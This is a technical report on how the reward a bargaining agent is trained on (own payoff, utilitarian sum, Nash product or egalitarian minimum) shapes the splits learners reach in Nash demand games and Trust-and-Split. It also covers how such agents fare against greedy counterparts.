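# Training bargaining agents on social welfare: the splits they reach and what they lose to selfish counterparts

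## Demand games and the rewards a bargaining agent can be trained on

Bargaining is the problem of dividing a gain that two parties can have only if they agree on how to divide it. Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for as little as 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but the seller wants a price near 100 and the buyer wants one near 60. Economists call the difference of 40 the surplus, and they call the payoffs the two sides get if talks fail the disagreement point.

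Software now does some of this bargaining. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, list energy trading, traffic management and the allocation of manufacturing services among its uses. A designer can write the program's strategy by hand, or let the program learn one by playing many practice games for a numerical reward. The obvious reward is the owner's own gain, but researchers have often used a joint measure instead, such as the two sides' total, partly because selfish training can leave both sides worse off. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that this happened with chatbot-style models trained only on their own gain, which learned to play greedily. But an agent rewarded for the total may give most of the surplus to a counterpart who wants all of it.

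### The demand game

The mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed two ways to analyze bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. The first is to list the properties a good solution should have and deduce the solution from them. The second is to model the negotiation as a game in which each player chooses a course of action. According to the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, a very simple model of the second kind followed in 1953, and economists now call it the Nash demand game.

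Two players simultaneously claim shares x and y of a surplus of 1. If x + y is at most 1, each gets what they claimed, and nobody gets any remainder. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose both players are selfish and player 2 claims some y strictly between 0 and 1. Player 1's best claim is exactly 1 − y, because claiming more breaks the deal and yields zero, while claiming less yields a smaller share. Likewise, player 2's best reply to a claim of x is 1 − x. So whenever x + y = 1, neither player can gain by changing their claim alone, which makes the pair of claims a Nash equilibrium. A 0.9–0.1 split is an equilibrium, and so is a 0.5–0.5 split.

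At the ends of the range, one player no longer has a unique best claim. A player who faces a claim of 1 gets nothing whatever he does, so claiming 0 is as good as claiming anything else. For the same reason, there is one wasteful equilibrium, in which both players claim 1 and get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only his own claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that a game can have uncountably many equilibria. The demand game is a clear example. If both players are selfish and correctly predict each other's demands, they will waste nothing, except in the equilibrium where both demand 1. But these assumptions don't determine how the players divide the total, which is the only thing they disagree about.

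In practice a player has to guess the other's claim, so a reputation for holding firm helps. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to claim 0.7 with probability q and 0.5 otherwise. Claiming 0.5 earns player 1 an average of 0.5 × (1 − q), while claiming 0.3 earns 0.3 for certain. Player 1 therefore does better to claim 0.5 when q is below 40 percent and 0.3 when it is above.

Experiments use a coarser version. Guy and colleagues simulated one in which two players split a whole number of money units q over a fixed number of rounds. The players see each other's demands after every round and may demand anything from 1 to q − 1. These bounds remove the wasteful equilibrium, since a player who faces a demand of q − 1 can still collect 1.

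### From a reward to a policy

A policy gives a probability to each action in each situation, such as 0.8 to claiming 0.5 and 0.2 to claiming 0.6. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities. After the agent plays a batch of games, the algorithm compares the reward from each game with an average, raises the probability of the actions that led to above-average rewards, and lowers the probability of the rest. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained small neural networks this way, with a bonus for randomness so that they kept exploring. Piche and colleagues took the average over other games that began from the same random draw, so that the agent's actions were not credited for a lucky draw.

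The algorithm maximises a number that the designer can compute in any way, so that number need not depend on money or on the owner. Guy and colleagues, for instance, add to the player's profit a second term for how fully the two players together exploit the game's potential, and the weight between the two terms is adjustable. This report therefore distinguishes the own payoff, which is what the agent's owner gains from the outcome, from the training reward, which is whatever the algorithm maximises.

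When two agents learn at once, the usual simplification is for each to treat the other as part of its environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that if such learners settle on fixed, non-random strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the designer has replaced the owners' payoffs with other training rewards, it is an equilibrium of the game defined by those rewards, which may be quite different from the game the owners are playing. The condition that the learners settle also matters. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, stresses that the simplification is exact only while the other agent is fixed, and fails when both are changing.

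### The rewards

The players' own payoffs are u₁ and u₂, and their payoffs at the disagreement point are d₁ and d₂. The table gives player 1's training reward under each scheme, and its value when the players of a demand game split the surplus 0.7 to 0.3 and both get zero at the disagreement point. The welfare formulas follow *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), and the mixture follows Peysakhovich and Lerer.

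| Training reward | Formula | Value at 0.7 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | u₁ | 0.7 |
| Utilitarian welfare (sum) | u₁ + u₂ | 1 |
| Nash product | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) | 0.21 |
| Egalitarian welfare (minimum) | min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂) | 0.3 |
| Mixture, with α = 0.25 | (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂ | 0.6 |

Player 2 gets the same reward as player 1 in the three welfare rows, but 0.3 in the own-payoff row and 0.4 in the mixture row. A welfare reward therefore removes the conflict between two agents that both train on it, while a mixture generally only reduces it.

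The prosocial weight α runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent is selfish. At 0.5 the reward is half the sum of the two payoffs, so it ranks outcomes the same way the sum does. At 1 the reward doesn't include the agent's own payoff. Some experiments also use inequity aversion, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the two payoffs are unequal.

Two of these formulas need care when used as rewards. For the minimum, Stastny and colleagues also require the outcome to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative gives one player more without giving the other less. The minimum alone is 0.3 for both (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so a learner rewarded only with the minimum has no incentive to claim the 0.4 left over in the first split.

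Rewarding agents with the product of payoffs also causes a problem when players randomize. In one game from Stastny and colleagues, two players each choose between two concerts and get something only if they choose the same one. The payoffs are 4 and 1 at one concert and 2 and 2 at the other, so the product is 4 either way. If the players toss a shared coin to choose, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5. Stastny and colleagues compute Nash welfare by multiplying these averages, which gives 4.5. But an agent that receives the product after each game still averages 4, so the coin doesn't increase its reward. The sum of payoffs avoids this problem because the average of the sum equals the sum of the averages.

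### Two item-division games

In the demand game, the surplus is 1 however the players split it. Most of the experiments use games where the items are worth more to one player than to the other, so the split also changes the total, and different splits can maximize different welfare functions.

The negotiation game of Cao and colleagues has three types of item: peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game draws between 0 and 5 of each type. Each player also draws a value between 0 and 10 for one unit of each type and sees only their own values. The players take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or making a new one. They can also send non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols. The experimenters opened or closed the proposal and message channels separately. Both players get zero if they run out of turns or if one accepts a proposal that asks for more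 items than exist.

The number of turns is random, between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit of ten, the first player could stall until the end and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept or get nothing.

In one game recorded by Cao and colleagues, the pool held 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry. A valued these at 8, 7 and 1 points a unit, and B at 8, 3 and 2. B's final offer was to keep 4 peppers and 1 cherry, which gives B 35 points and A 37. The sum is 72, and the maximum is 77, reached when each item goes to whoever values it most. Cao and colleagues rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They divide a selfish agent's points by what the whole pool would be worth to it, so A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.61, although A has more points. Prosocial agents both receive the same reward, the sum of their points divided by the maximum sum, which here is 0.94.

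Piche and colleagues designed Trust-and-Split for language models. The game lasts ten rounds, and in each round the players divide 10 coins, the only kind of item. They draw different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sees only his own hand, so at the start of a round neither knows what the coins are worth to him. The players take turns sending one message each, then claim a number of coins at the same time. Both see the hands and claims before the next round. Over many rounds, each player should hold the winning hand about half the time.

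Players in this game still receive coins when their claims total more than 10. A player who claims a coins while the other claims b receives 10a / max(10, a + b), so claims of 10 and 5 yield about 6.7 and 3.3 coins. Under this rule a larger claim never yields fewer coins, so in a single round a selfish player should always claim all 10. If both do so, they get 5 coins each, worth 50 points to the winning hand and 5 to the other, and each player averages 27.5 points a round over the two roles. If they gave all the coins to the winning hand every round, each would average 50.

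Trust-and-Split is therefore a different kind of test from the demand game. If one player claims all the coins, the other can claim them all too and still get half, whereas in the demand game he gets nothing whatever he claims. Piche and colleagues use the same proportional rule in a companion game, Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each player can see the other's values, which are 1 or 10 a unit.

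### Measuring the damage

Two agents that train together can fit their claims to each other. One may learn to claim 0.7 and the other 0.3, and they do fine together. But two 0.7 agents from different training runs get nothing when paired. Stastny and colleagues therefore distinguish self-play, the average performance of policies trained jointly, from cross-play, the average performance of policies trained independently. They split cross-play further by whether the two agents trained on the same welfare function. Their motivating case, in which two companies each train a negotiating system and deploy it without consulting the other, is cross-play.

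A greedy counterpart, one that seeks only its own payoff and claims most or all of the surplus, is a harsher test than an ordinary stranger. Two measures of the harm it does are useful, both in own payoff whatever the agent trained on:

- Exploitation loss is the agent's payoff in self-play minus its payoff against the counterpart.
- Selfish shortfall is the payoff that a selfishly trained agent would get against the same counterpart, minus the payoff that this agent gets.

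Exploitation loss and selfish shortfall can differ. Suppose a hypothetical counterpart in a demand game always claims 0.8. An agent trained on the Nash product claims 0.5, which gets it 0.5 in self-play but 0 against this counterpart, so its exploitation loss is 0.5. A selfish agent that had learned to deal with this counterpart would claim 0.2 and get it, so the selfish shortfall is only 0.2. No training reward could have recovered the other 0.3, because the counterpart never lowers its claim. An agent that claims 0.1 against everybody gets 0.1 both in self-play and against this counterpart. Its exploitation loss is zero, but it still gets 0.1 less than the selfish agent would.

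The selfish shortfall depends on how the selfish agent trained. The one above trained against this same counterpart. A selfish agent trained only against copies of itself might well have learned to claim 0.5. It too would then get 0, and the first agent's shortfall would be zero.

It also matters whether the counterpart keeps learning. Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, updating both players after every batch of games, while Piche and colleagues paired agents that had finished training and also trained new learners against frozen ones. A learning counterpart that starts by demanding 0.8 might come down to 0.5 if the agent refuses anything less than half. Refusing could therefore be the most profitable response to a counterpart that can still change, even though it looks like pure loss against a frozen one.

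## The split that each welfare function ranks highest

Suppose two players, A and B, can divide a surplus of 10 units in any proportion, and both get zero if they fail to agree. If each unit is worth 1 to both players, the payoffs add up to 10 in every split that uses all 10 units, so the sum ranks 9 and 1 equally with 5 and 5. The product of the payoffs is highest at 5 and 5, where it is 25, compared with 9 for a split of 9 and 1. The minimum payoff is also highest at 5 and 5.

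The three functions rank different splits highest when the agents value the units differently. Suppose A and B divide ten units, each worth 2 to A and 1 to B. If A gets x units, the payoffs are 2x and 10 − x. The sum, 10 + x, is highest when A gets all ten. The product, 2x(10 − x), is highest at x = 5. The minimum is highest where the two payoffs are equal, at x ≈ 3.33.

| Units to A and B | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
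|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 20 and 0 | **20** | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 and 5 | 15 | **50** | 5 |
| 3.33 and 6.67 | 6.67 and 6.67 | 13.3 | 44.4 | **6.67** |

All three belong to one family. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) writes it as a generalised mean, which raises each payoff to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks splits as the sum does. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and at minus infinity it is the minimum. Values of p in between give intermediate splits. In the example, the best ratio of A's units to B's is 2 to the power p/(1 − p), so p = 0.5 gives A two thirds of the units and p = −1 gives A about 41 percent.

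How often the functions disagree depends on the choices available. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) generated problems with three proposals, each affecting three equal groups. When every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product favoured different proposals in 162 of 19,657 problems. When outcomes could fall anywhere from 1 to 101, they disagreed in about 17 percent of problems, and people asked for the best compromise strongly preferred the product's choice. In the ten-unit problem, where the agents divide a surplus, the sum and the product disagree whenever the two values differ.

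The welfare functions do agree in ruling out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two stable outcomes, one with payoffs of 15 for player 1 and 10 for player 2, and the other with payoffs of 1 and 11. Player 2 prefers the second, but its sum, product and minimum are all lower.

The disagreement also shrinks if A can pay B. A could take all ten units, worth 20 to him, and pay B 10. Both would then have 10, the best available result on all three functions, though the sum would be 20 whatever A paid. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) reaches this result for bargainers who value money roughly linearly. They make the trade with the highest total, then use money to equalise their profits. A one-off demand game doesn't allow such a payment, so the three functions rank different splits highest.

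### Rescaling, diminishing value and fallbacks

Rescaling A's payoffs so that a unit counts as 0.5 for him instead of 2 leaves his preferences unchanged. But the sum is now highest when B gets everything, and the minimum is highest when A gets 6.67 units instead of 3.33. The product still peaks at five units each, because rescaling multiplies the product of every split by the same factor. Larger numbers for A give him more under the sum and less under the minimum, which matters once owners report their own values.

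Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same effect in an agent that learned to gather gold, gems and swords in a grid world, with a separate reward for each resource. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards tended to neglect swords. When the experimenters raised the reward for swords to 50, it went after swords and ignored gems. An agent that maximised the product gathered roughly the same mix before and after the change. Each agent was balancing three goals rather than bargaining with another agent, but the arithmetic is the same.

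A designer can remove the problem by dividing each player's gain by the most that player could get, as Cao and colleagues do for their selfish agents. Equalising these fractions gives another rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the example, it sets 2x/20 equal to (10 − x)/10, which again gives five units each. The rule is not sensitive to scale, because doubling a player's payoffs also doubles the most that player could get, so the fraction stays the same. Garrido-Merchán mistakenly lists it as sensitive to scale.

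So far, each unit has been worth the same to a given player. Suppose instead that each additional unit is worth less, so that A's payoff is twice the square root of his units and B's is the square root of hers. The sum is then highest when A gets 8 units and B gets 2, the product when each gets 5, and the minimum when A gets 2 and B gets 8. The sum no longer ranks the all-or-nothing split highest because A's last units would add less to his payoff than B's first units would add to hers.

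If each extra bit of the surplus is worth less than the last to only one player, that player does worse under the product. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with a surplus of 1, where A's payoff equals his share and B's equals the square root of hers. The product is highest when A gets 0.667, and the minimum is highest when he gets 0.618. The product depends on proportional changes in payoffs, and a one percent larger share raises A's payoff by one percent but B's by only about half a percent, so A gets twice B's share. Economists treat a curve like B's as risk aversion, so a risk-averse player gets less.

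The same example shows again that the best split can depend on scale. With the surplus counted as 1 unit, the sum is highest when A gets 0.75. If the surplus is counted as 10 units and the two formulas stay the same, A's best share becomes 97.5 percent under the sum and 27 percent under the minimum, but it remains two thirds under the product.

The highest-ranked split can also depend on the disagreement point. If each unit is again worth 1 to both players and A has an outside offer worth 4, the product of the gains, (x − 4)(10 − x), and the smaller gain are both highest when A gets 7. In effect, A first receives 4 and the players halve the other 6. The sum does not include the disagreement point, so it ranks a split of 2 for A and 8 for B level with all the others, although A would do better to walk away.

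Nash's own example shows this with goods. Bill and Jack own nine items between them and can barter but have no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The highest possible sum is 18, and several trades reach it because three items are worth the same to both men. In one of these trades Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4, and in another Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* therefore studies an individually rational version of the sum, which allows only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

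A designer who uses the product or the minimum has to supply the fallback payoffs, and Garrido-Merchán observes that designers usually leave them implicit. The product can also give a higher score to an outcome that is worse for both players. If both have outside offers worth 4, a deal at 5 and 5 scores 1 × 1 = 1. If both claim nothing, each ends up 4 below the fallback, and the score is (−4) × (−4) = 16. Nash considers only outcomes where neither player falls below the fallback, and a reward function needs the same restriction.

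### The axioms, and comparing one person's payoff with another's

Nash starts from the fact that if a person's choices among gambles are consistent, numbers can represent how much he likes each outcome, but his choices don't fix the scale. Multiplying all the numbers by 3, or adding 5 to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent. Setting the no-deal outcome to zero settles what to add, but the multiplier is still arbitrary, so the solution shouldn't depend on it.

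Nash then imposes three conditions. The players don't settle on an outcome if another is better for both. If they would choose an outcome from a set of options, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. If the situation is symmetric, they get equal payoffs.

Only the rule that picks the outcome with the highest product of payoffs meets these conditions. Rescaling both players' payoffs can turn that outcome into (1, 1). No available outcome can then have a sum above 2, because Nash lets players bargain over gambles, and a gamble that mixed a little of such an outcome with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line where the payoffs sum to 2. If the whole square were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable options doesn't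 change that choice, so (1, 1) is the solution.

In the ten-unit example, dividing A's payoffs by 10 and B's by 5 turns them into x/5 and (10 − x)/5. The problem is now symmetric, so the solution is five units each. The split would be the same if A valued each unit at 100, because the argument doesn't depend on comparing A's gain with B's.

Maximising the minimum requires comparing utilities between players. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, defends solutions that keep the players' gains in a fixed ratio, and the minimum is the case where the ratio is 1 to 1. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend the idea to larger groups, on the principle that people who cooperate should get equal compensation, measured in utilities that can be compared between people. The monotonicity axiom, which requires that nobody lose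 when the available options improve, favours these solutions.

The product violates monotonicity. Suppose two players can reach payoffs of (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) or (10, 0), or any gamble among them. The product is highest at (7.5, 7.5). If we add the option (10, 7), the players can do better than 7.5 each, but the product is now highest at (10, 7), so player 2 loses half a point. Maximizing the sum also moves the players from (7.5, 7.5) to (10, 7). Maximizing the minimum gives each player about 7.7, so both gain. Samet and Kalai show that, given some other weak axioms, the egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones.

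Kalai also derives the proportional solutions from a requirement on step-by-step negotiation. Players who first settle part of a problem, then use that settlement as the fallback when they negotiate the rest, should reach the same outcome as in a single negotiation.

Stastny and colleagues trace the sum to the economist John Harsanyi (1955). He argued that if a society and its members all choose consistently among gambles, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its ranking must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His argument doesn't determine the weights. Giving everyone a weight of 1 means deciding that one point for A matters as much as one point for B, and the choices of A and B alone cannot establish that.

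*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a divide in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no meaning of their own, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. For bargaining software, maximising the sum or the minimum of the payoffs therefore makes the most sense when both payoffs are in money or another shared unit. If each owner scores outcomes in private points, the split that maximises the sum or the minimum depends partly on how the owners chose their points.

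### One round or the long run

Suppose A and B divide 10 units in each of many rounds, each unit is worth 1 to both, and A gets everything in odd rounds and B in even ones. In each round, the product and the minimum of their payoffs are zero, the same as with no deal. But over time each player averages 5 units a round, and the product and minimum of those averages are 25 and 5. These are the highest possible scores, and the same as if the players split every round equally.

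There are reasons both for averaging payoffs before computing welfare and for computing welfare in each game before averaging. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives the payoffs (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Averaging payoffs first gives the first policy higher welfare, even though its welfare is zero in every game. Fan and colleagues chose to score each game separately and then average, because they did not want to call a policy fair if it treats someone unfairly every time.

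The literature on learning with several objectives calls the average of each run's welfare "expected scalarised returns" and the welfare of the average rewards "scalarised expected returns". According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, scoring each run suits cases where a single run is what matters, and scoring the averages suits policies that run many times while rewards accumulate. Scoring each run therefore suits two strangers haggling over a used car, since one who gets nothing has no later round, while scoring the averages suits a buyer and a supplier who negotiate every week.

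Stastny and colleagues score the agents' average payoffs, as they did in the concert game. In their asymmetric Coin Game, the sum of payoffs is highest when both agents always collect a coin that favours one of them. Under a welfare function that also penalises inequality, the disadvantaged agent occasionally takes a coin of its own, which compensates it across rounds.

When each game is scored separately, it also matters whether the reward is the product or its square root. Both rank guaranteed outcomes in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. A policy that gives both players 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an average product of 50, against 25 for a policy that always gives both 5. With square roots, both policies average 5. An agent rewarded with the raw product after each game therefore has an incentive to gamble on both players' behalf.

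### The arithmetic for Trust-and-Split

If the winning hand gets h of the ten coins in a round of Trust-and-Split, the payoffs are 10h and 10 − h.

The sum, 10 + 9h, is highest when the winning hand gets all ten coins, so that each player averages 50 over many rounds. The product is highest when each player gets five coins, which is also the split two greedy players reach, and each player then averages 27.5. The minimum is highest when the winning hand gets only 0.91 of a coin, which gives both players 9.09. Whole-number claims can produce this split exactly, because the proportional rule awards 0.91 and 9.09 coins when the winning hand claims 1 coin and the other claims 10.

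All three functions rank the same split highest when applied to long-run averages. The two averages can't add up to more than 100, and giving every coin to the player with the winning hand yields 50 and 50, which maximizes the sum, product and minimum. Turn-taking in this game has the same effect as A's payment to B in the one-off example.

A designer could also score the total of each ten-round game, which falls between the two. If one player holds the winning hand in seven rounds, and each player gets all the coins in the rounds they win, the totals are 700 and 300. If the leading player gave away one coin, they would lose 10 points and the other would gain 1, which lowers the product. This would raise the product only if the leader's total were more than ten times the other's, which happens only when the same player wins all ten hands. The minimum, by contrast, rises until the leading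 player has given up about 36 coins and both have about 336 points.

| Average payoff per player per round | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare scored each round | 50 | 27.5 | 9.1 |
| Welfare scored on ten-round totals | 50 | just under 50 | about 40 |
| Welfare scored on long-run averages | 50 | 50 | 50 |

These figures are calculated from the rules, not from training. The middle row assumes that each hand is equally likely to favour either player and that the players choose the best division for the whole sequence of hands, which would require knowing the hands in advance. Two of the numbers can be checked, because Piche and colleagues measured 27.5 for selfishly trained agents playing each other and 49.9 for agents trained on the sum. They did not train agents on the product or the minimum. Agents that learned to maximise the per-round product perfectly would earn no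 more than greedy agents, and agents that did the same with the per-round minimum would earn a third as much.

### Why these rewards don't add up over time

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't directly score long-run or whole-game payoffs, though that would be the obvious response. It maximises the sum of the rewards collected at each step. Rewards the agent has already earned are a constant in that sum, so the best action depends only on the current situation. This property, known as Bellman's principle of optimality, lets an algorithm learn the value of each situation separately.

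The sum of two players' payoffs is additive across rounds, but the product isn't. If the players have already collected a and b, and will collect a′ and b′ from now on, the final product is (a + a′)(b + b′), which contains the cross terms ab′ and a′b. The best split of a round therefore depends on what each player already has. Suppose each of two rounds offers 10 units, and A got all 10 in the first. Giving A x units in the second makes the product (10 + x)(10 − x), which is highest at x = 0, so B should get everything. If B got the first 10, A should get everything. The best split for the minimum also depends on earlier payoffs, and *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the minimum among the non-additive objectives.

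Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the two players but not over rounds, because the log of a player's total is not the sum of the logs of his payoffs in each round.

Fan and colleagues show how much Nash welfare an agent can lose by forgetting the past. In their example, chance first gives one point to one of n users, and the agent then picks one user to leave out while everyone else gets a point. An agent that remembers who got the first point can leave that user out and always reach a Nash welfare of 1. An agent that acts only on the current state averages at most 1/n, or one half with two users.

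Welfare Q-Learning changes standard Q-learning in two ways. For each situation and action, it stores a list of estimated future rewards, one per user, instead of a single number, because the welfare of two added lists is not the sum of their welfares. The agent also keeps a running total of what each user has received. It adds each possible action's estimates to this total and takes the action whose combined list has the highest welfare. A user who has done badly so far therefore gets priority.

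Fan and colleagues prove that the stored estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. The estimates describe what users would get from an agent that ignored the running totals, so they serve only as a rough lower bound. The researchers also show that maximising expected Nash welfare is at least as hard as dividing indivisible goods among many people to maximise the product of their utilities, a problem for which no known efficient algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best division. Their proof allows any number of users, so it doesn't show that the two-player case is as hard.

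In one simulated test, a taxi could serve several routes, with a separate reward for each. Welfare Q-Learning reached the highest Nash welfare of the methods compared, and it beat an agent that used the same stored estimates without the running totals. The best weighted sum scored worst, because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route. A policy of taking turns, which served one route for 227 steps and then switched, came close to Welfare Q-Learning. Turn-taking did noticeably worse in the grid world, where gold, gems and swords appeared and vanished at random.

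Long-run averages are easier to handle. Fan and colleagues note that an algorithm can efficiently compute the best policy for the Nash welfare of expected rewards when the problem is small enough to tabulate. Taking the derivative of the log of the product also shows that a small change in policy raises the product of the average gains exactly when it raises a weighted sum of them, with each player's weight equal to 1 divided by his current average gain. A designer can therefore train with an ordinary additive reward and update the weights as the averages move. If A averages 30 and B averages 10, a point for B counts three times as much as a point for A. In Trust-and-Split, two copies of the same agent have equal averages, so the weights are equal and the reward is the sum.

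## The split that two learners reach when both are paid the same welfare

A welfare function ranks every split of the surplus, but each of the two learners adjusts only its own claim and keeps the changes that raise its reward. They can therefore settle on a split other than the highest-ranked one.

When both players in a demand game with a surplus of 1 receive the same reward, whether the sum, the product or the minimum of their two payoffs, they are playing a game of common interest. Two learners can still settle on a suboptimal outcome.

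### Why every exact split is still an equilibrium

A selfish player's best reply to a claim of y is 1 − y. This is still a best reply under all three welfare functions, because none of them falls when one payoff rises and the other stays the same. So every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 1 is still an equilibrium.

The shared reward does change the wasteful equilibria. When both players receive the sum, both claiming 1 is no longer an equilibrium, because either player can raise the reward from 0 to 1 by claiming 0 instead. Only the exact splits remain as equilibria. When they receive the product, both claiming 1 is still an equilibrium, because switching to 0 also gives a reward of 0. Both claiming 0 is an equilibrium too. When they receive the minimum, any pair of equal claims below 0.5 becomes an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the minimum alone.

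Garrido-Merchán treats a common reward as the simplest case of a potential game, in which one function tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player alone changes its action. Learners who accept only improvements can't cycle in such a game, so they must eventually stop, at a point that depends on where they began. Garrido-Merchán also distinguishes a planner, who sets both players' actions and can choose any of the best pairs of claims, from two learners, who each set their own action and must arrive at the same pair. When welfare is the sum of payoffs, there are infinitely many best pairs.

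A common training trick doesn't help. To make the learning signal less noisy, designers often give each agent the difference between the actual reward and the reward the pair would have earned had that agent taken some default action. Garrido-Merchán proves that this doesn't change the equilibria. If the reward is the sum and the default is a claim of 0, the difference is the agent's own claim if the deal goes through, and minus the partner's claim if it doesn't. So as long as the claims fit, an agent trained on the sum has the same incentive to claim more as a selfish agent. The two differ only in what they lose if the deal fails.

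### Starting from 0.7 and 0.3

Suppose the learners have reached claims of 0.7 and 0.3 and can change them in steps of 0.1. The table gives the shared reward after each small change by one player and, for comparison, at an equal split.

| Shared reward | At 0.7 and 0.3 | Player 1 drops to 0.6 | Player 2 drops to 0.2 | Either player claims 0.1 more | At 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
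| Product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the reward is the sum of the two agents' payoffs, the pair already has the highest possible reward and no incentive to split more equally. An unequal split is therefore consistent with the reward, even if the designer hoped for an equal one.

Under the product reward, an equal split would be better for both players, but any change by one player alone lowers the reward. Player 1 would have to drop its claim to 0.6 and accept a reward of 0.18 until player 2 raised its claim to 0.4, which would bring the reward to 0.24. A learner that keeps only changes that raise its reward never makes the first move. If both changed at once, the reward would rise immediately, but neither controls the other's claim.

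When the reward is the smaller of the two payoffs, player 1 can lower its claim to 0.5 without changing the reward, which depends only on player 2's 0.3. Player 2 can then raise its claim to 0.5, which increases the reward from 0.3 to 0.5. But player 1's move alone doesn't increase the reward, so it happens only if the learner sometimes switches between claims that earn the same reward.

The choice of welfare function matters more before the claims use up the surplus. Suppose the players start at 0.2 and 0.4, and each raises its claim at a speed proportional to how much doing so increases the reward. Under the sum, both claims rise equally fast and stop at 0.4 and 0.6, which preserves the initial gap of 0.2. Under the product, raising a claim increases the reward more when the partner's claim is larger, so the smaller claim rises faster and the players stop at 0.44 and 0.56. Under the minimum,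 only the smaller claim rises, until both are at 0.4. The players then stay there with 0.2 unclaimed unless something disturbs their claims.

### What exploration noise does near the edge

Learners' random exploration during training changes which claims are rewarded well. Claims of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to exactly 1, the largest total that allows a deal, so the deal fails if exploration raises either claim even slightly.

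Suppose each player makes its intended claim in 70 percent of games, claims 0.1 too much in 15 percent and 0.1 too little in the other 15 percent. If both are rewarded with the product of their shares and player 2 intends to claim 0.3, player 1 earns an average of 0.168 by claiming 0.7, because the deal fails whenever player 2 claims 0.4. Claiming 0.6 earns 0.18. Player 1 therefore lowers its claim to 0.6, player 2 then earns more by claiming 0.4 than 0.3, player 1 lowers its claim again, and the pair ends at 0.5 and 0.5.

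When slips happen 5 percent of the time in each direction, Player 1 still earns more by claiming 0.7 (0.196) than by claiming 0.6 (0.18), so the split doesn't change. Player 1 would lower its claim only if slips in each direction exceeded about 11 percent. For Player 2, who has the smaller claim, the threshold is 29 percent, so the player with the larger claim yields first.

If players can change their claims by tiny amounts and the noise is spread smoothly around each intended claim, any amount of noise is enough to move the pair along the edge towards equal claims. An extra 0.01 adds the same risk of a breakdown whichever player claims it, but it adds 0.007 to the product if player 2 claims it and only 0.003 if player 1 does. Player 2 therefore raises its claim at a point where player 1 would rather lower its own.

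Under the minimum, even less noise is enough, because any chance that player 2 slips upwards makes claiming 0.7 strictly worse for player 1 than claiming 0.6. Under the sum, noise makes the claims more cautious but not more equal. With the 15 percent slips, either player gains by lowering its claim by 0.1, and once one has done so, the other has no reason to. The claims end at 0.6 and 0.3 or at 0.7 and 0.2, depending on who adjusts first.

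Noise also lowers payoffs. When two players aim for 0.5 each but slip this often, they fail to make a deal in 23 percent of games, and each averages about 0.37. A designer would therefore want to reduce the noise as training goes on, and the pair then stays at whatever split it has reached.

Garrido-Merchán describes log-linear learning, in which one player at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its payoff. Raising the inverse temperature makes worse choices rarer, and as they become rarer, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest potential. When both players receive the same reward, the potential is that reward, so product welfare and minimum welfare both lead to an equal split in the long run.

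Training can take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. At an inverse temperature of 100, a pair trained on the product spends about 55 times as much time at 0.5 and 0.5 as at 0.7 and 0.3, and player 1 leaves 0.7 about 5 percent of the times it reconsiders. At 1,000, the pair would eventually spend almost all its time at the equal split, but player 1 leaves 0.7 only about once in ten trillion turns. A training run at that setting would end at whichever split it reached first.

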